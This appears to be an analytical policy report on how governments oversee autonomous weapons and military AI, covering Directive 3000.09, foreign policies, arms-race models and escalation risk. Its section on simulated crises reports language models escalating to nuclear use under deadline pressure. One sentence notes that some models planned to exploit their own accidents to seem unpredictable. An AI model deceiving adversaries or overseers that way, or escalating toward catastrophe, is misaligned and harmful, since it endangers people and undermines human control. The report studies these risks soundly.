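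A state has the most control over a system it builds itself, but few states can afford to build the most advanced ones. Nguyen writes that even the United States cannot replicate the technology it now depends on. Building is more realistic for narrow systems, such as a classifier for one kind of radar image, where the armed forces hold the best data and a small team can maintain the system. Even then, the state will usually buy the chips from someone else.

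The choice can differ from task to task. If a headquarters could not go a week without translation or its target files, it needs a model for that work on its own machines, even a weaker one. For work that can wait, a better model in a supplier's cloud may be worth the risk. Before relying on the local model, the headquarters should run for several days with the cloud service switched off. Otherwise it will first learn how much weaker the local model is during a dispute or a war.

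## What do governments require before they field autonomous weapons?

A government has the most power over a weapon before its troops come to depend on it, when officials can still reject the design, order more tests or restrict its use. The best-known public rules for this stage are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets with nobody supervising them, although many people believe it requires a human in the loop. Such weapons must pass the directive's tests, and senior officials must approve them before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from that approval, and one official can waive it.

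### Which weapons the directive covers

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sorts weapons by how much an operator decides before an attack. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated. It is "operator-supervised" if its operators can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

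A specific target group is something like a particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank. A drone sent after a column that its operator has seen is semi-autonomous, while the same drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous. Homing missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews fire them in a way that makes them likely to find only the chosen targets. A Ukrainian drone that keeps heading for a marked target after losing its link would also be semi-autonomous.

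Just Security identifies a gap in this definition of semi-autonomous weapons. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks. If they may, a weapon can search for targets on its own and still count as semi-autonomous.

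As with the Altius drone, a weapon's category also depends on how a force uses it. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The Turkish manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out the strikes. Examining the drone would not settle the argument, because the same machine can operate either way. The directive deals with this by requiring American commanders to get new approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

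Mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons fall outside the directive. The last two exclusions have become more important since 2023. A language model that carries out cyberattacks needs no approval under the directive, however independently it acts. Maven, the American targeting software, also appears to be excluded unless officials count it as part of a weapon. The reviews described below would therefore probably not have covered the error behind the strike on the school in Minab, where people approved an out-of-date target and struck it with ordinary cruise missiles. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it would also send far more software to the same few reviewers.

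### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who studies an area, chooses a time and sends in an autonomous weapon could satisfy the requirement without seeing any of the targets.

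When the department released the revised directive, Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for it, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The belief that it does may come from officials' descriptions of current practice, such as the assurance to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The department could change that practice without changing the directive, and it already anticipates doing so in its April 2026 targeting doctrine. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing such weapons.

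The American government defends the vagueness of "appropriate" by arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and battlefield. That is reasonable, since missile defence may allow only ten seconds of attention, which could be far too little for an attack near a town. But the directive gives no example of too little judgement, so it is hard to show that anyone has broken the rule. In practice, the reviewers decide what is appropriate case by case, out of public view.

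### What the tests must show

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through testing that gives "sufficient confidence" of three things:

- They work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- They complete an attack within the time and area that their commander intended, or else break it off or ask an operator what to do.
- They are robust enough to keep both the chance and the consequences of failure low.

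The second requirement covers the limits a force sets before launch. If jamming has cut the weapon's link to its operators, it cannot receive instructions and has to abort the attack.

The directive rightly ties the amount of testing to the harm that an unintended attack could do, but it does not define "sufficient confidence" with a number. The limit might be one attack on the wrong object in 100 uses, or one in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that a weapon meets the first limit takes about 300 trials without a failure, and the second takes about 30,000. The directive makes minimum thresholds for risk and reliability a research priority, which suggests that the department did not have them in 2023. It also notes that low risk does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

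Testing continues after a weapon enters service. Engineers must check that a software change has not damaged critical safety features, and new modes of operation may need their own tests. These rules formally apply however the department buys the weapon, including through the fast "middle tier" route. Under the directive, the Pentagon's operational test office sets the standards, judges the results and decides when changes need new tests. That office now has about a third of the civilian posts it had in early 2025.

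### Two reviews by senior officials

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

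| What they check | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Tests have demonstrated it, with the real displays, training and doctrine |
| Failures | The design keeps their chance and consequences low | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in data, surroundings or use |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
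| Correction | No separate check | Engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

The first review also covers risks to people and objects that are not targets. The second review is the better check on the weapon because it deals with evidence rather than mainly with designs and promises. But by the time it takes place, the department may have spent years and a great deal of money on the weapon, which makes it harder to refuse.

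A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. The armed service that owns the weapon has to submit it, so that service first judges whether the changes are substantial. A working group of officials from across the department can advise, but only if asked.

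### The exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews, though they still need testing and legal review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
2. operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if they engage equipment and not people
3. operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles in the same way
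4. autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The second exemption appears to cover Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. The argument for it is that navies and armies have used such defences for decades and cannot do without them. But it also means that the senior officials need not examine the kind of autonomous weapon with the best-documented fatal errors, the Patriot shootings of 2003. Their review might not have prevented those accidents, but it includes questions about displays and training, both of which investigators criticised.

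The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not remove the requirements for human judgement, testing or legal review, which are in other parts of the directive. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. This rule also applies to any successor to the directive. Until the end of 2029, another law requires annual reports to Congress on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons.

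### Which requirements build trust and which preserve control

Some of the directive's requirements give people reasons to expect few errors, and others let people see and correct what the weapon does.

| Grounds for trust | Means of control | Some of each |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests against an adapting enemy | Displays that trained operators can readily understand | Limits on time and area, with an automatic stop |
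| Retesting after changes | Clear feedback on the system's status | Training in what the system can and cannot do |
| Protection against tampering and hacking | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Monitoring after fielding |
| Technology and data that staff can audit | The ability to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways | Software that engineers can quickly reprogram |

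The last item in the control column comes from the department's 2020 AI principles, which the directive incorporates. It is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, because nobody can deactivate a drone that has lost its link. Such a drone can meet the requirement only if onboard software detects bad behaviour and stops it, and the state must then trust that software too. Most of the items in the control column no longer apply to such a weapon after launch.

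### The revision that was due in September 2026

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026, within 90 days of the order, and to review it every year after that. No revised text was public by early December, so people outside government do not know whether a new version is in force or what it changes. The lack of a public text does not show that the directive is unchanged, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Congress should know more, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to report and explain any change to the directive within 30 days.

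The previous revision took just over ten years to arrive and changed little. Kahn (2023) judged in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that it mainly clarified existing policy. Reviewing the directive annually will suit the technology better, but a weapon that takes five years to develop could pass its first review under one set of rules and its second under another.

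A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that 90 days might be too short to work out how the changes would affect American troops. He argued that weaker safeguards would risk attacks on friendly forces and on civilians in countries that host American bases, and that those countries might then withdraw the use of their bases or airspace. He added that this possibility gives an enemy a reason to cause such an accident deliberately, by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon has fielded too quickly. He cites no case of this, but it is plausible, because an enemy who can fool a classifier can choose when and where to do so, including beside an ally's town. Gallego also asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to civilian harm.

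In a January speech at SpaceX, quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Hegseth argued for speed, saying the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". This is an assertion, since nobody has measured either the risks of delay or the impacts of imperfect alignment.

A better argument comes from the directive's wording, which requires software that engineers can reprogram quickly but sends a weapon back for two senior reviews when the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. If each full cycle took three months and the enemy changed its decoys every two months (invented figures), every approved version would be out of date when it arrived. Officials could fix this without weakening the review by approving a range of changes in advance and naming the tests that each new version must pass.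 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, so it is unclear how slow the process is.

### What Congress may write into law

A secretary of defense can rewrite a directive, but only Congress can repeal a statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the draft that the committee finished on 10 June. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and goes some way towards saying what it means. Weapons would have to:

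- allow human supervision
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate data
- keep records of how they selected targets

The draft would make the senior reviews a legal requirement and set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The register might be one of its most useful provisions, because accident investigations alone cannot show how often a system nearly goes wrong. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

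Read literally, the requirements for supervision and manual control are stricter than the directive, and a drone built to fight without a radio link could not meet them. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. A final law would need to specify whether an automatic stop counts as a means of intervention. Under the draft, the test office would confirm that the weapons work, but the administration's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

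The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is less demanding. It requires the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department.

Neither version had become law by early December. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint text. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to be settled together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, and the parties were far apart on the total. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate provisions, is likely to chair the committee that drafted them. If Congress drops the provisions this year, they are likely to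 return. Congress is also considering whether to create a command for autonomous systems, which Hegseth wants by October 2027.

### How closely projects follow the policy

The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's programme for "responsible AI". That programme is based on a 2021 memo with six "tenets", including the trust of the troops who use the systems, and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the department was carrying out the programme. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten of them, including systems for recognising targets and processing surveillance.

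Four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the first finding stronger, reporting that none of the requirements matched in those four cases. Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. That result is harder to interpret, because a team that has found risks may be more careful than one that has found none.

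The survey covered one project in each of ten parts of the department, so it does not show that 40% of the Pentagon's AI projects ignore the tenets. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps towards following them. Not all ten were weapons, so the survey does not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because monitoring is how a force learns that an enemy or a change of season has made its test results out of date. An official who does not know whether monitoring will happen has probably not planned or budgeted for it.

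The tenets are also weaker than rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo rather than a formal department instruction. The office that helps projects apply them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, leaving about one person for every 126 uses of AI. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to share solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

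The 2022 plan treated "responsible AI" as a way to make systems trustworthy so that troops would adopt them sooner. GAO reports that under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, the term also means using models without usage limits that could restrict lawful military applications. This added requirement applies to the supplier's contract, and a model can meet it without being any more reliable.

### Britain, NATO, China and Japan

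Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the defence ministry published in November 2024. It covers all military AI, including software like Maven. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and projects must assess their ethical risks and refer the most serious to higher levels. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one. The British government has declined to officially define autonomous weapons, which avoids disputes over categories but makes it hard for outsiders to tell which weapons the policy excludes.

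NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021 and revised its strategy in 2024. Members agreed that systems should be reliable, that people should be able to trace and understand how they work, and that users should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The revised strategy also calls for shared testing arrangements. But NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so each government decides whether its own systems meet the principles. That could cause trouble in a joint operation, where one member's troops may have to rely on an autonomous weapon that only another member has tested.

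China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its clearest statement is a 2022 paper for the UN talks, which describes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently must have all five to be unacceptable, so one that people could stop would not count. Hardly any armed force would want a weapon with all five. China could therefore support a ban on such weapons and still build almost anything that the United States is considering.

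Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on equipment that uses AI. Officials sort projects by risk, and high-risk projects go through a legal and policy review and a technical review. Japan does not allow the development of lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. Of these four approaches, Japan's most resembles the American senior review, but it begins with a prohibition that the United States has not adopted.

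| | Role for people | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate" judgement, without approval of each attack | Tests, legal review and, for most autonomous weapons, two senior reviews |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate" involvement | Risk assessment and legal review, with the most serious risks referred upwards |
| NATO | Appropriate interaction between people and machines, with the ability to deactivate | Left to each member |
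| China | Some human control, or the ability to stop the weapon | No published procedure |
| Japan | Human involvement in any lethal attack | Risk sorting, then legal and technical reviews |

These written rules don't show what governments do in practice. The American evidence on practice comes from auditors who report to Congress and publish much of what they find, and China has nothing comparable. Any comparison therefore risks making the United States look the least careful because it discloses more of its problems.

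### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

In November 2023 the US State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration, which is not legally binding, says states should test military AI rigorously, define its uses clearly and keep the ability to deactivate systems that do not behave as intended. The Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsements by late November 2024, none from China or Russia.

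The declaration asks states to train the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Directive 3000.09 requires similar training but does not mention that bias. If the pattern in Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey holds for individuals as they learn, a short course could satisfy the declaration and still make the bias worse. A stronger commitment would be to measure how often trained operators accept wrong advice from AI.

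Talks on a binding agreement began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017. Its recent drafts would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and would regulate the rest. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have gone further and called for a pre-emptive ban. The United States opposes a ban and argues that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians.

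The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, backed further talks by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among those against. The secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the experts' mandate ran up to the convention's review conference that November. Just Security reported that by July the talks had still not met their main goals, largely because states disagreed over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. Even when a review conference agrees to open negotiations, governments must still agree on a text and ratify it, and the agreement binds only those that join.

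### Pledges on nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to maintain human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. An early version of the Political Declaration included the same pledge for other states to endorse, but the final version omitted it. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia has joined neither this statement nor the 2022 pledge.

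The joint pledge of 2022 covers both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the information that reaches a leader, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. The Senate committee's proposed ban is also narrow, since it would forbid AI to decide on a launch but not to help choose nuclear targets. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, humans had full control of the decision, and the danger came from the warning. The statement by Biden and Xi does not rule out a launch that a leader orders because an AI system has wrongly reported an attack.

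## Does competition make states rely on systems too early?

Testing takes time, and a government may fear that a rival will use the time to get ahead. The argument for haste is that a state waiting for proof of reliability will have fewer autonomous weapons when a war begins, and crews with less practice using them. It could then lose to a rival that accepted more risk.

### A model of early fielding

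Suppose two states each choose whether to field a new weapon early or wait until they have tested it properly. The table shows one state's results in invented units, where *x* is what a state loses because its own early weapons are unreliable.

| | Rival waits | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 3 | 1 |
| State fields early | 4 − *x* | 2 − *x* |

If *x* is zero, a state gets 1 more by fielding early, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore field early and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, describes a choice about autonomous weapons with the same structure.

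Once *x* exceeds 1, waiting is better whatever the rival does, so a state doesn't need the rival to promise to wait. But planners act on the losses they expect. If *x* is really 2 and both governments think it is 0.5, both field their systems early and end up with nothing.

If a state that waits while its rival fields early gets 0 instead of 1, its best choice can also depend on what it expects the rival to do. For *x* between 1 and 2, waiting is best if the rival waits, and fielding early is best if the rival fields early. At *x* = 1.5, a state should field early if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so.

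People in a simplified race behave somewhat like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice raised the chooser's risk of a setback, much as *x* does. Fear of falling behind and an opponent's risk-taking both encouraged unsafe choices, and a taste for risk alone did not explain them. Defence planners have more information than these players and more people to answer to, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

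### How large are the losses, and who sees them?

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed that an unreliable weapon can kill its own side's troops. Senator Gallego's warning about allies raises the possibility of a larger loss. If a country withdrew the use of an air base, the United States might lose more than it would gain from several thousand drones. No ally has yet done this because of an autonomous weapon.

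There is better evidence of wasted money. Reuters obtained videos of a US Navy test off California in July 2025, in which one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error. The Pentagon then paused a software contract worth nearly $20 million. Tests are meant to find such faults, but one of the boatbuilders was already making dozens of boats a month, under Navy commitments of at least $160 million, and any fault that needs new hardware has to be fixed in all of them.

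Fielding a system quickly does not always bring large losses. The Pentagon rushed mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan, and casualties in these vehicles were about 75% lower than in Humvees, according to Hicks and Sherman's *Move Fast and Scale*. But the programme used only proven technologies, so much of the testing had in effect already been done.

Governments can also overlook *x* in peacetime. The public learned of the boat collision from leaked videos, and the Pentagon has since moved its weapon test reports off the open internet. Officials rarely stay long enough to see the results of what they start. If the worst faults appear only in war, and the chance of war is 3% a year (an invented figure), an official who serves two years has about a 6% chance of being in office when they appear. The benefits of early fielding also come mainly in war, but an official can claim credit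 as soon as a system is delivered.

### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Hicks and Aaron Sherman, her former speechwriter, say the main motive was China's rapid military build-up and put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. To save time, officials took steps in parallel that they usually took in sequence. For example, three offices might confirm a requirement in one secure call instead of passing a memo along for weeks. Hicks said at the time that this did not mean building weapons before their design was finished.

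By summer 2025 the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of autonomous systems through Replicator, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, said thousands more were on contract. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025, "cannot say for sure" whether the programme met its goal.

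Competition with China clearly led to an ambitious deadline, but it is less clear that it led to early fielding. Ordinary obstacles remained, including a 2024 budget that Congress passed six months late. The delay also doesn't show that the Pentagon used the time for better tests. The Congressional Research Service still listed doubts about whether the systems had enough range for the Pacific and could work in bad weather, and some members of Congress had struggled to get information. Secrecy kept useful details from China, but it also made the systems harder for outsiders to judge.

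Hicks wanted the announcement itself to deter China. When each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, such an announcement could instead lead the rival to hurry. There is no public evidence that this one did, and some Chinese commentary dismissed the plan as "wishful thinking".

The targets have since grown. Eurasia Review's *U.S. Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had ordered 30,000 drones under a later programme and planned to order 60,000 more. Owen West, then head of the Pentagon's innovation unit, justified the urgency by saying adversaries were expanding their drone forces "at an alarming rate".

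### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

West now leads Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up on 30 September 2026 to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. In The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Hegseth argues that war is changing faster than "the process to support it". Under a memo of 30 November, the command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027, and a choice of commander is due to President Trump by 7 January.

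Congress could slow this down. Vincent reports that such a command must be authorised by law, but according to a National Law Review article, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. Support for the command in this year's defence bill looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The November memo notes that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers without new legislation.

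In an October letter reported by MeriTalk, West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, promised that the Pentagon would base its purchases on evidence. Systems would grow or lose funding according to their performance in competitions, exercises and combat, and would "not be declared ready on paper". This is a better rule than buying to meet a numerical target, and it could reveal *x* before the Pentagon has bought much.

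How well a drone contest works as a test will depend on what the organisers measure. A contest that scores hits will not show how often a drone attacks friendly vehicles unless the course includes some. Short contests also miss rare faults. By the rule of three, 50 flights without a wrong attack show only that the rate is probably below about 6%. Combat is the most realistic test, but troops and bystanders suffer when a weapon fails there.

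A rival proposal in the Senate would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review article. The organisation responsible for getting drones into service would then also judge whether they were ready.

### Ukraine's rapid fielding

Ukraine provides the best case for fielding weapons quickly and improving them in use. A country under invasion may gain much less from waiting than the value of 1 used in the model. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that long wars make delay more harmful and encourage hasty deployment, though it leaves open whether they do so more than ordinary competition in AI would. The value of *x* may also be lower in Ukraine, because units there can discover common faults within days and a failure often means losing only a cheap drone.

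Observers cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that Ukraine has used as many as 10,000 low-cost uncrewed systems a month. Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times. But these figures do not measure how well autonomy works. Ukraine's sea drones, for example, are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, according to Reuters. The US Navy wants boats that can move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. Ukrainian units that face jamming have often limited autonomy to the last stretch of an attack. Ukraine's experience supports fielding simple, human-controlled machines quickly more than it supports the Navy's plan.

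It may also transfer poorly to a war in the Pacific. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

### How far do Chinese commanders trust AI?

American officials justify their haste mainly by pointing to China, but outsiders know little about how much Chinese commanders trust AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. The experts who wrote them saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, and many worried that China's military was behind. If experts in both countries fear falling behind, both countries have the motive that led to unsafe choices in the race experiment. However, the articles are several years old.

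More recent evidence comes from *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched its articles for statements that a human commander keeps final authority when forces use AI. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but the number of articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share making this point increased only from about 5% to about 6%. Lim acknowledges that an official newspaper shows what the institution is willing to endorse, not what officers privately believe.

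The newspaper does publish doubts about military AI. In June 2026 it described AI that tells commanders what they want to hear as a "severe threat", according to the South China Morning Post. It has also suggested that automated decision-making may struggle in fast-changing combat, according to FPRI (2025), an American research institute.

China's leaders may have a reason to rely on AI that has little to do with the United States. Xi Jinping has removed five of the six men he appointed to the top military commission in 2022. According to Lim, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argue from thousands of procurement requests that the leadership may want AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim doubts that this would work. Officers who fear a purge may exaggerate their units' readiness, and decision-support software would then be trained on false reports.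 Targeting software trained on sensor data would be less affected. If Lim is right, *x* could be large for Chinese decision support, and officers could not safely explain why.

### How automated systems could escalate a crisis

An accident that starts a war harms both sides. Suppose that each state's early weapons lower both states' payoffs in the original table by 0.9. Fielding early alone then gives 3.1, still slightly better than the 3 from waiting together. If the rival has fielded early, joining it gives 0.2 and waiting gives 0.1. Both states therefore field early and get 0.2 each. A state that waits is still harmed by its rival's weapons, so this kind of loss does less to discourage haste.

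*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a more extreme result, in which rivals deploy early even though they expect this to leave them worse off. The paper models a race to artificial general intelligence and assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. It suggests that the model could plausibly apply to autonomous weapons too, but a short lead in drones rarely brings such a large gain.

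Opposing systems could escalate a clash by reacting to each other. Suppose patrol drones from two states meet at sea and a fault makes one of them fire. State A's system responds with *a* times the force it detects, and state B's with *b* times. Each full exchange multiplies the force by *ab*. If both numbers are 1.5, the force grows about 58-fold in five exchanges, which would take less than two minutes at 20 seconds each. If B's number is 0.6, *ab* is 0.9 and the clash dies down. One restrained side can therefore stop the escalation, but neither state knows how the other has programmed its drones, and a state known to respond weakly may invite attacks.

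*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this danger to stock market crashes, except that violence could spread before people can intervene. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but nobody has the power to halt two opposing armed forces.

Faster warfare could also leave leaders less time to make decisions about nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that every nuclear power would keep people in charge, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. It suggests that weaker states losing ground might be the most tempted to automate, though it grants that AI might make more rational decisions.

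### Simulated crises with language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides declared an intention and privately chose an action from a list of 30, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full nuclear war occurred three times, once by choice and twice because the simulation's random accidents escalated a lesser nuclear action. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost them all, but it escalated much further when it had a deadline and won 75% of those games.

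The rules encouraged escalation, since the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory at the other's expense. They also made accidents common by giving each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of one. There were about 13 such actions per game, so even a 10% chance would produce an accident in about three games out of four. Payne reports accidents in 86% of games.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less use of nuclear weapons than Payne did. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. The models chose from fixed options and answered each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they threatened it in 8% to 22% of answers. Both studies tested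 GPT-5.2, so the rules and time pressure in Payne's games probably explain much of the difference.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A headquarters that asked only once would not know whether it had received the model's usual advice. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

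Neither study compared the models with people in the same situations or tested how a model's advice affects real officers. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested. The studies therefore cannot show how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. Their results do indicate that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method yet exists to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

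### Hotlines, shared test standards and agreed limits

An incident hotline would let a state tell its rival that an attack was an accident. In Payne's games, only the side that had an accident knew it was one, and its opponent saw an ordinary escalation. But a caller can lie, and some of Payne's models produced plans to seem unpredictable by exploiting their own accidents. A message would be more convincing if the caller also withdrew its other drones. Hotlines are also too slow to stop the two-minute clash described above, though they might help officers prevent the next one. To stop such a clash, the drones themselves would need to pause after a first exchange of fire.

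Rules for encounters could help prevent incidents. The American and Soviet navies agreed on such rules for their ships and aircraft in 1972. A similar agreement could require drones to keep a minimum distance from the other side's ships and not to aim targeting radar at them. Each side could use its own sensors to check compliance, without inspecting the other's software.

Shared test standards would address a different problem, the difficulty of observing *x*. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* recommends that the United States talk to China about AI decision support to reduce the risk of miscalculation. It describes binding commitments as unlikely but agreement on minimum technical standards as possible. The two governments could agree on how to test for a type of failure without revealing their results. Better tests would be useful even if the rival ignored the standard, because a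 state that finds its own losses would exceed 1 has reason to wait regardless. If the tests showed that *x* is small, however, they would remove a reason for caution.

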